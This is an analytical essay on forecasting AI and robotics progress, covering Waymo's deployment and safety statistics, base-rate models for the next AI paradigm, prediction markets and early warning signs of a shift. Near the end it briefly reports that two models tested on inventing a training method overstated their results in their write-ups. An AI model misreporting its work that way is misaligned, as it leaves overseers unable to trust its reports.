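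Waymo grew slowly at first. More than two years after the Phoenix opening, it had only just passed a million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). By the end of June 2026, the total was over 270 million, according to Waymo. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The fleet still has only about 4,000 cars. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

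The lag of 20 to 30 years is somewhat misleading, because no single method took that long. The cars of 2007 relied mainly on lasers, maps and hand-written rules, and engineers added deep networks only after 2012. The lag from AlexNet to Phoenix was eight years, which is close to the lags for grasping and walking. The 13 years between the Urban Challenge and Phoenix are harder to discount, since the cars could already drive in 2007. Engineers spent much of that time finding rare failures and reducing how often they happened.

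### How much driving shows that a car is safe?

Rare failures are slow to fix partly because they are slow to observe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much test driving it would take. Suppose a car has a probability F of failing in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, testers need enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

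n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F.

To show that a car fails less than once in a million miles, testers must drive it about three million miles without a failure. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing that a car has a lower death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a lower injury rate would take just under four million miles without a reported injury.

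These are minimum figures, because they assume a perfect record. By the same reasoning, one fatal crash raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares similar estimates from RAND, Volvo and the driving-technology company Mobileye, which range from 5 to 30 billion miles depending on how large an improvement the testers want to show. It argues that all three rely on a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few.

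A large fleet can cover these distances much faster. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so it would take about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, but about 40 years to cover 8.8 billion. Its cars have also been involved in fatal crashes, though other drivers may be to blame. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of waiting cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Strictly speaking, every substantial software update also restarts the count, because different software drove the earlier miles.

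The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that over 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo did this analysis itself, although Quartz (2026) notes that the underlying research was peer-reviewed. Analysts cited by Quartz also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

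A good average safety record has not been enough to satisfy regulators. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 because its cars kept entering construction zones. In one case, three of them drove into a closed section of Route 101. Waymo says the recent Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would barely affect its injury statistics. The company had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the same fault in June. Yet its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). California also suspended the permit of a rival, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 whom another vehicle had knocked into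 its path. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

For most robot work, the same formula gives a more hopeful answer. To do a 20-step job right 99 times in 100, a robot can fail only once in 2,000 steps. Proving that it meets this standard takes about 6,000 steps in a row without a failure, which is 300 jobs, or 50 hours if each takes ten minutes. Proving that a robot is safe could take far longer. If a regulator required less than one injury per million hours of work in people's homes, proof would take three million hours without an injury, or about a year for 1,000 robots working eight hours a day. Reliability at warehouse work can therefore be checked quickly, but the need to prove safety around children and pets could delay home robots long after they can do the chores.

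### Brooks's four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people make badly wrong predictions because they jump between processes that run at different speeds. He thinks a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A gold rush follows, in which major variations on the idea appear about every six months and everything seems to be changing. Hype moves even faster. Brooks writes that in San Francisco, AI agents went from nothing in mid-2025 to being advertised on the sides of buses a year later.

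Deployment is much slower. Brooks estimates that software takes 20 years or more, even though copies cost nothing, because businesses are reluctant to change how they work. Hardware takes longer because someone has to build supply chains and support customers. Reshaping an economy takes longest, and he says electrification, container shipping and similar technologies each needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do it. His main robotic example is the car. He first heard a talk about one driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012, and in 2026 took a Waymo that didn't drop him off at his house. *Deployment at scale takes decades*, an earlier post by Brooks, describes an idea he had 40 years ago that took 30 years to start becoming practical.

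His research and deployment scales are compatible with the much shorter lags in the table, because the table covers only the time from a breakthrough, when most of the research is over, to the first paying customer, when most of the deployment is still to come. A forecaster who read "seven years" as the time until robots are widespread in the world's warehouses would be making the mistake he describes.

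The numbers are less secure. Brooks chose his examples, and other technologies have spread faster. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release, and most American adults owned a smartphone within about six years of the first iPhone. Both spread over existing networks, which robots mostly can't do. His car example also mixes two of his own scales. By his definition, deployment begins with a solidly engineered product, which driverless taxis became in 2020 at the earliest. The six years since then are too few to show that scaling takes decades, and Waymo's rides recently grew about tenfold in two years.

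Brooks has a stronger case about what counts as driverless. Remote staff can give Waymo's cars instructions, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the remote team helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. Waymo's cars are the most successful robots of their kind, but they still fall a little short of the employer's standard of paid work with nobody standing by to rescue the machine.

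### Are the old lags too long for the next method?

One reply to Brooks is that earlier methods had to wait for technology and funding that now exist. Brooks himself makes much of this case in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025), slides from the year before his essay. He calls the present a golden age for deploying robots. Smartphones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters have done the same for motors and batteries, and a $3 processor made for home appliances outperforms the main processor of a robot from 15 years ago. Developers can train thousands of virtual robots at once in simulators. Investors are also willing to fund robots. Waymo alone raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

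This reply is convincing about the wait for a demonstration. A convincing robot came four years after the breakthrough in the case of grasping, and three years after in the case of transformers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the following week one of its employees had the model paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, according to Understanding Robots. No one had to build a new robot or wait for a new simulator. However, the model had to pause for seconds between movements, so it was far from ready for paid work.

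The reply is weaker about reliability, mainly because of driverless cars. They had better funding than any other robot in the table, excellent simulators, and a body that car makers had been perfecting for a century, but they still needed 13 years after the Urban Challenge. The money paid for more test miles, which helped engineers find rare failures sooner, but engineers then had to fix them one kind at a time. The spending hasn't yet produced a profitable business either. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

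Simulation will also help some robots more than others. Stanford University warns that simulators often miss the complexity of physical surroundings and favour situations their designers have prepared for. This matters much more for a robot unloading a dishwasher than for one crossing a factory floor. Where failures do little harm and contact is simple, a new method might plausibly reach paying customers in two to five years, faster than most of the cases in the table. For varied handling work around people, none of the four cases is complete yet, so there is no past lag on which to base a shorter estimate.

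## Can the date of the next shift be estimated from past ones?

If today's methods are not enough for capable robots, the lags in robotics will start when the next method arrives, and that date is unknown. One way to estimate it without analyzing the technical details is to choose a reference class (a set of similar past cases) and find its base rate (how often the event has happened). AI has had only a handful of paradigm shifts, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones the forecaster counts.

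### A forecast from age alone

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a forecast of this kind in his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was answering people who think language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can. They conclude that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. Alexander replies that the new paradigm might come soon.

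His six landmarks on the way to today's models are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. How long we should expect to wait for the next paradigm depends on how far back in this sequence it branches off. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, so he is waiting for something about as new as the transformer was.

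To put a date on it, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. Suppose a paradigm lasts T years in all, and we happen to look at it at a random moment in its life, when it is a years old. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The paradigm will end within t more years if T is no more than a + t, which is the same as saying that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is

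1 − a/(a + t) = t/(t + a).

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for something equally new is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the median wait for a shift that big is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five. Alexander concludes that even a sceptic about language models should accept a 25% chance that the necessary paradigm arrives in the next three to five years.

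The formula also gives transformers a 10% chance of being replaced within one year and a 10% chance of lasting at least another 81 years. The distribution's very long tail makes the average wait infinite, so the median is more useful.

### Are we looking at a random moment?

The argument predates its use in AI. The astrophysicist Gott (1993) based it on the Copernican principle that we should not assume we occupy a special place, and applied it to the future of the human species. In his preceding essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander explains the intuition with two geysers. According to their signs, the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt sooner. He recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says understanding the process is better.

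Philosophers and physicists have argued about whether the rule works even then. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* sets out Gott's derivation to criticise it, and *Against the Copernicans* (2007) objects in general to getting precise probabilities from so little data. The last step of the derivation is the weak one. Whatever T is, we had an even chance of arriving in the second half of it. But once we learn that the thing is nine years old, the chance may no longer be even, because we may know something about how long such things last. For example, we know enough about human lifespans not to expect a 90-year-old to live to 180.

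Forecasting from an age therefore requires a prior, a belief about lifetimes held before learning the age. The formula t/(t + a) follows exactly if the prior weight on each lifetime T is proportional to 1/T, which makes a lifetime of 10 to 20 years as likely as one of 100 to 200. That prior seems to put too much weight on long lifetimes here. It implies a 10% chance that transformers will still have no successor in 2107, which is hard to believe in a field only about 70 years old. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, accept that some details of Gott's argument fail but defend its main insight, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to have a longer future. That insight seems reasonable for AI methods, since one that has gone nine years without being replaced has shown some durability.

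People also don't ask the question at random moments. In 2018 the rule would have given a median of one year for the transformer's successor, but hardly anyone was asking. A reader's comment under the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a similar point about AGI. If the number of people interested in the date grows exponentially, most of them will ask near the end of the wait, and the median person will ask one doubling before it ends. If interest doubled every two years, the median wait would be two years instead of nine. But this reasoning gives two years whenever anyone uses it, so it would be about right for most of the people who ever ask and wrong in most years.

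The rule has the opposite fault, because its estimate grows by a year for every year without a shift and so is always longest just before one. By Alexander's dates, a forecaster using the rule in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years for the next landmark, which came in 2010, and one using it in 2016 would have expected to wait another six years for the landmark that came in 2017.

### Counting arrivals instead

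A different model gives a shift the same chance of arriving every year, however long ago the last one was. If shifts arrive at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−rt).

On Alexander's own list, three landmarks (the transformer, chatbots and reasoning) arrived in the 16 years after 2010, so the rate r is 3/16 per year and the chance of another within five years is about 61%. Over the whole list, five landmarks followed the first neural networks in about 75 years, which makes r 1/15 per year and the five-year chance about 28%.

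| What counts as a shift | Model | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any landmark; the last was in 2024 | t/(t + a), a = 2 | 2 years | 71% |
| Any landmark; three in 16 years | Constant rate | 3.7 years | 61% |
| Something as new as the transformer, 2017 | t/(t + a), a = 9 | 9 years | 36% |
| Any landmark; five in 75 years | Constant rate | 10.4 years | 28% |
| Something as new as deep learning, 2010 | t/(t + a), a = 16 | 16 years | 24% |

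All five rows use the same short list, but their estimates range from 24% to 71%, mostly because they differ in what they count. Reasoning models are on Alexander's list, but they look more like an evolution of the existing paradigm than a shift. Without them, the count since 2010 falls from three to two, and the five-year chance falls from 61% to 46%. Even if everyone agreed on the three, that would be too few events to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate gives a five-year chance between 18% and 94%.

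The list also reflects hindsight, because it includes only the ancestors of today's language models. It has no entries between 1967 and 2010, although someone compiling such a list in 1985 would surely have included expert systems.

Much progress doesn't come in countable events. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year or faster, largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

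### Counting effort instead of years

Alexander considers the objection that researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next paradigm should take longer. He answers that fields also gain researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will soon add to the effort. He therefore treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait.

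This defence fits the constant-rate model better than his own rule. If advances come at roughly constant intervals, the chance of one each year shouldn't fall as time passes, but under t/(t + a) it does. A nine-year-old paradigm has a 10% chance of ending within the next year, and after nine more years without a shift, that chance drops to about 5%.

Whether growth in research shortens the wait depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose that research effort grows by 11% a year. If the problems get no harder, so that each year of one researcher's work has the same chance of success, the field will match the effort of the past nine years in about four and a half, and the median wait will fall from nine years to about four and a half. But if the problems get harder, so that each 1% added to all the work done so far has the same chance of success, steady growth in total work will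 give the field the same chance every year. The median will then stay at nine years, however fast the growth, unless the field grows faster than it did in the past. Alexander expects faster growth once AI systems do research themselves, but that prediction can't be derived from a base rate.

The 1% definition comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy on when AGI might arrive. Davidson preferred it because the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that each further step took more work.

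He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, a classic way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats each year of research as a trial with an unknown chance of success. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). The rule is too optimistic for a hard project. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that it would have given the researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten.

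Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N, by looking at other ambitious projects. Among 11 major scientific and technological advances he examined, the median took 75 years. He settled on a first-year chance of between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success within t more years, after n years of failure, works out as

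t / (t + n + N − 1).

This is Alexander's formula with N − 1 extra years added to the age, to represent how hard a sensible person would have expected the problem to be at the outset. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. With N = 300, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by 2036, was about 4%. Laplace's rule, the same formula with N = 2, gives 20%.

The chance by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when Davidson counted trials by research effort. The number of researchers in the United States had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11%. With each 1% of growth counted as a trial, a year of AI research contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. Even steady growth matters in this model, because the expected difficulty is a fixed amount of work, which a fast-growing field finishes sooner.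 When Davidson counted growth in computing power instead, he got 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that there is no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability to assign to it. Davidson calls all his arguments for the probability he chose fairly weak. More importantly, he deliberately left out any evidence of how close researchers already were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission now probably makes them too low.

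### When nobody can say what would count

Prediction markets are another way to estimate the date, since traders can use any evidence they like. But they need a question with a definite answer. *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, lacks one. It drew only three traders, who gave a 57% chance of a release by the middle of 2026.

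The question is "fuzzy", according to its description. The new paradigm has to be a significant advance that is "different in some way". Larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) do not count, but a "near-infinite" one would, as would an autonomous agent that developers could build on. One trader asked how much a model would have to do with images and sound to qualify, and another suggested that the next paradigm might be fewer hallucinations. Companies have since sold many AI agents, and a trader could reasonably say either that the paradigm arrived with them in 2025 or that they are the old models with better tools. The 57% is therefore partly a forecast about AI and partly a guess at how Manifold, which decides the outcome, will interpret "paradigm".

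Better wording helps only partly. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on whether "transformer-like" models will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The 129 traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which copies the bet, have put the chance at 64%. The 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which has almost the same proposition, have put it at 98%. Some of the gap may reflect when people last updated their forecasts, but the wording probably matters too. Manifold's traders asked whether hybrids of transformers and other designs would count, and one had to ask Rush about a common variant.

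Two smaller markets differ mainly in what has to happen for them to resolve yes. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires one model with a substantially new design that matches ordinary transformers on most tasks and clearly beats them in some important way. Its six traders put the chance of that by the end of 2026 at 39%. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* requires a shift across the whole field, and its five traders put the chance at 16%, even though it allows a year longer. Counting from May 2026, t/(t + a) gives about 15% for the same date, but the match means little with only five traders.

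Very exact terms can also make a question measure the wrong thing. Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters* requires language models to supply at least three-quarters of the parameters in the most capable AI system at the end of 2029. If that system has leaked and nobody can establish its parameter count, the answer is "no". A company's secrecy could therefore produce a "no" even if language models met the threshold. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sensibly advise forecasters to choose targets that people can judge without ambiguity, but the targets that are easiest to judge are often not quite the ones that matter.

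### What a base rate is still good for

Genewein and colleagues think it nearly impossible to predict what a true shift would change, though they add that this is no reason to dismiss the possibility of one. A base rate can't describe the next paradigm, but it makes certainty in either direction hard to defend. Someone who is sure that nothing will replace the transformer before 2040 has to explain why it should last so much longer than earlier methods did. Certainty about a replacement next year also needs a specific reason to expect one then. For a shift on the scale of the transformer or deep learning, a reasonable starting estimate is a chance of between a quarter and a third over five years. The chance is probably better than even for a shift on the scale of reasoning models.

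Forecasters should rely less on those figures once they know something about what causes shifts. Alexander himself doubts that shifts arrive at random. He thinks the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling the old one still brings results. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, then rapid progress because the computing power will already be in place. If he is right, the transformer's age matters much less than whether scaling still works.

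## What signs would show that a shift is coming?

If companies change methods only when the old one stops producing gains, as Alexander expects, a forecaster can watch for progress to stall instead of counting years. Other early signs might be failures that no new model fixes, a weaker method that improves faster, a general system that overtakes specialised ones, or money and researchers moving to another method. Any of these can be a false alarm, and some appear only after the shift has begun.

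### Returns to scaling that flatten

Developers usually track scaling through a model's loss on text it has not seen before. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. In most experiments it has fallen with training computation C roughly as

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

L∞ is the loss that no model can remove because the text itself is unpredictable, and researchers fit A and α to the data. α is small. If it is 0.05, using ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the removable loss. The curve therefore always looks as if it is flattening, so a better warning sign would be new models with higher loss than the curve fitted to earlier models predicted.

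OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the loss of OpenAI's base models, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

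Pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anyone who saw the figures in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached its limit. The loss then began to fall about seven times faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

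LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the flat stretch occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the 2026 models combined two years of ordinary research with computing power that was already available. OpenAI likewise credits most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment, and only a small part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Still, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, seems right to read the curve as evidence against a ceiling. The loss of Anthropic's Claude models has also kept falling, according to the curve that the company's chief science officer published in December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities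 for pacing the frontier*).

Loss also doesn't reflect every gain in ability. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Reasoning models arrived while loss was flat, so a forecaster who watched only loss would have seen a stall just as progress sped up.

### Does one surprising score break the trend?

METR also estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for the full version of o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the record set two months earlier.

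To test whether this was a break, we first need the trend without the new score. From o1 to GPT-5 the horizon grew 4.5-fold in eight months, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. Six more months at that rate gives

3 × 2^(6/3.7) ≈ 9.2 hours.

The longer trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with a doubling time of 5.3 months, predicts about 6.6 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's confidence interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours. Both predictions fall inside it, so the score is compatible with no change in the trend or with a dramatic one, since a true value of 66 hours would mean a doubling about every six weeks. The interval is this wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting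 harder to measure.

More scores help, but an analyst can still mistake chance variation for a shift. A trend line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the analyst can choose where to put the bend. The bend should therefore improve the fit by more than chance would, preferably on several measures. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, it found none on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. A straight line fitted those results best, though progress on other measures had sped up. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of work.

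It also matters whether a break is a jump or a change of slope. A jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more. It is rarely possible to tell the two apart from a short record. METR has argued that a jump alone can't explain Anthropic's recent progress, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit well.

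### Failures that outlast several generations

In AI, Kuhn's anomalies would be tasks that each new model still fails. Learning from experience is a good current candidate. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. As of July, they showed little sign of improving. A plausible reason is that developers currently freeze a model's weights after training, so anything it learns later has to fit into its notes or the text it is processing.

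A failure can also persist because nobody has worked on it. Competition mathematics looked hard to improve on in 2021, but models had made great progress within a year. A failure deserves more weight if developers have strong reasons to fix it and larger models don't help. Developers have a strong reason to build models that learn on the job, since employers would pay a great deal for them, but one benchmark isn't enough to show whether larger models help.

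Benchmarks can hide failures too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in practice. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

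### A weaker method that improves faster

New methods usually start behind because engineers have spent years tuning the old one, so their rate of improvement can matter more than their current performance. Suppose the old method scores 70 on some test and gains 2 points a year, while a new one scores 40 and gains 10. The gap shrinks by 8 points a year, so the new method overtakes the old one in just under four years. But early gains are often easier. If the new method can sustain only 6 points a year, it takes seven and a half years to overtake.

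Results at small scale can also cause false alarms. Several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, have matched it in tests without clearly beating it. To show that a shift is coming, researchers would need to train a transformer and the alternative at several sizes and show that the alternative's advantage grows with size.

A lab may see the first signs of a shift before outsiders hear about them. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls that his team saw its first convincing results from training reasoning models in mid-2023. OpenAI released o1 more than a year later, so the company had early warning of a change that public benchmarks could not yet show.

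### When a generalist overtakes the specialists

In robotics, the best-documented crossover comes from the Toyota Research Institute. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues trained a general policy for two-armed robots on almost 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including their own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks. They then fine-tuned copies of it by giving each extra training on a single task, and compared these copies with specialist policies that had the same network design but had learned one task from scratch.

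The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The staff who judged the real trials didn't know which policy was running. They tested the policies in random order and used an overlay on the camera image to put the objects in the same places each time.

Overall, the fine-tuned generalist outperformed the specialists, both in simulation and on real robots. Its lead was largest where conditions differed from those in training. Of 16 simulated tasks it had already seen, it was clearly better on three in normal conditions and on ten when the researchers changed the conditions. It also learned new tasks from less data. The specialist never set a breakfast table from start to finish, and a generalist fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations outperformed it.

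Without fine-tuning, however, the generalist only matched the specialists in simulation and did worse on real robots in normal conditions. Broad training had become the best way to make a specialist, which is some way short of replacing specialists. The robotic counterpart of ChatGPT would have to beat them with no extra training. (The team later found an error in how it had rescaled the training data, which may have held the generalist back.)

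The size of the experiment matters as much as the result. If a robot succeeds with probability p over n trials, the 95% interval for its success rate is about

2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

wide. With 50 trials and a success rate near one half, that is 28 percentage points. Narrowing it to ten points takes about 384 trials. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that many robotics papers report statistical noise, so a crossover based on a few dozen trials should hardly move a forecast.

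They also found that performance rose smoothly as they added training data. The next crossover might still come from outside robotics, given the jump in robot control that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, achieved.

### Money and researchers

If the field were entering a crisis, we might expect prominent people to leave the dominant approach. LeCun, for example, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models. But most of the money still goes to the dominant approach. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

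Spending on this scale is weak evidence that the method will last, since investment in expert systems was also booming shortly before they fell out of favour. Researchers have also tended to switch methods late, as they did after AlexNet. A late sign may still be useful for forecasting robotics, because once robotics laboratories take up a method that has already worked elsewhere, a forecaster can start estimating the remaining delay before it affects robots.

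The most useful number would be the share of each company's experiments that goes to unfamiliar methods. Companies keep that to themselves.

### Will language models have to be replaced?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a drastic shift. He thinks the human cortex runs a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts almost blank and is simple enough for our small genome to specify. People with such brains invented language, farming and science without any text to copy. He thinks language models owe nearly all their power to imitating human writing, which lets them quickly reach the limits of existing knowledge but gives them no clear way to go further. He believes a small group could find the brain's algorithm and reach human-level AI quite suddenly, perhaps by training on a single gaming graphics card.

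Inventions seldom arrive complete, so partial versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably be useful first and give some warning. This is a better objection to a sudden shift than the usual one, that such a profitable idea would not stay hidden. Byrnes concedes that profitable ideas rarely stay hidden, but points to wheeled suitcases, which could have existed long before they did.

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what animals learn by watching and acting, and that a model trained to predict words cannot reliably predict what an action will do. He wants a model that predicts consequences abstractly, ignoring details such as how every leaf moves, and plans by comparing the predicted outcomes. If he is right, robots should be among the first to benefit.

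Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, set out a more modest "bear case" in 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to turn language models into reliable tools for tasks whose answers are easy to check, but to help little with other tasks. He thought they would never stay on track through long, unfamiliar projects. He expected some other approach to succeed eventually, probably in the 2030s, and thought it might be only a small change to the language model.

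The results of late 2026 count most against the idea that AI can't go beyond existing human knowledge. Naam notes in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that an OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is weaker evidence against Ruthenis's view, because proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check.

Open-ended research is a fairer test of Ruthenis's view. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them based on poor data, and they left more than half of one budget unspent. This closely matches what Ruthenis predicted,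 but the experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers.

AI models' research judgement also appears to be improving. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) describes TasteVal, in which 20 models proposed experiments on eight problems in AI development and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of 24 specialists with less than half the experimental computation. By this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results improved far more slowly, and all the tasks were quick to check.

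LeCun's case about robots is weaker now that a general model can control one at all. The board-game result still supports what he and Byrnes say about learning from experience.

The opposing case is that small improvements add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, a 33-fold gain from steps that averaged about 4.4% each. If developers add lasting memory and continued learning to language models through similarly small steps, the successor might have little in common with GPT-4, yet nobody could say exactly when the paradigm changed.

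This seems the most likely outcome on present evidence, mainly because any new method has to beat one that is still improving fast. The benchmarks are only weak evidence against Byrnes's scenario, since work by an obscure group would not appear in any of them.

### Could AI find the next method itself?

Epoch AI tested this fairly directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen, and paid for thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores can't show whether they would have invented it.

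Other contests have produced similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a training problem and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. METR gave six older models budgets of up to $10,000 each for the NanoGPT speedrun. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best gained about 1% and 1.5%, while people had been spending roughly $2,500 for each 1%.

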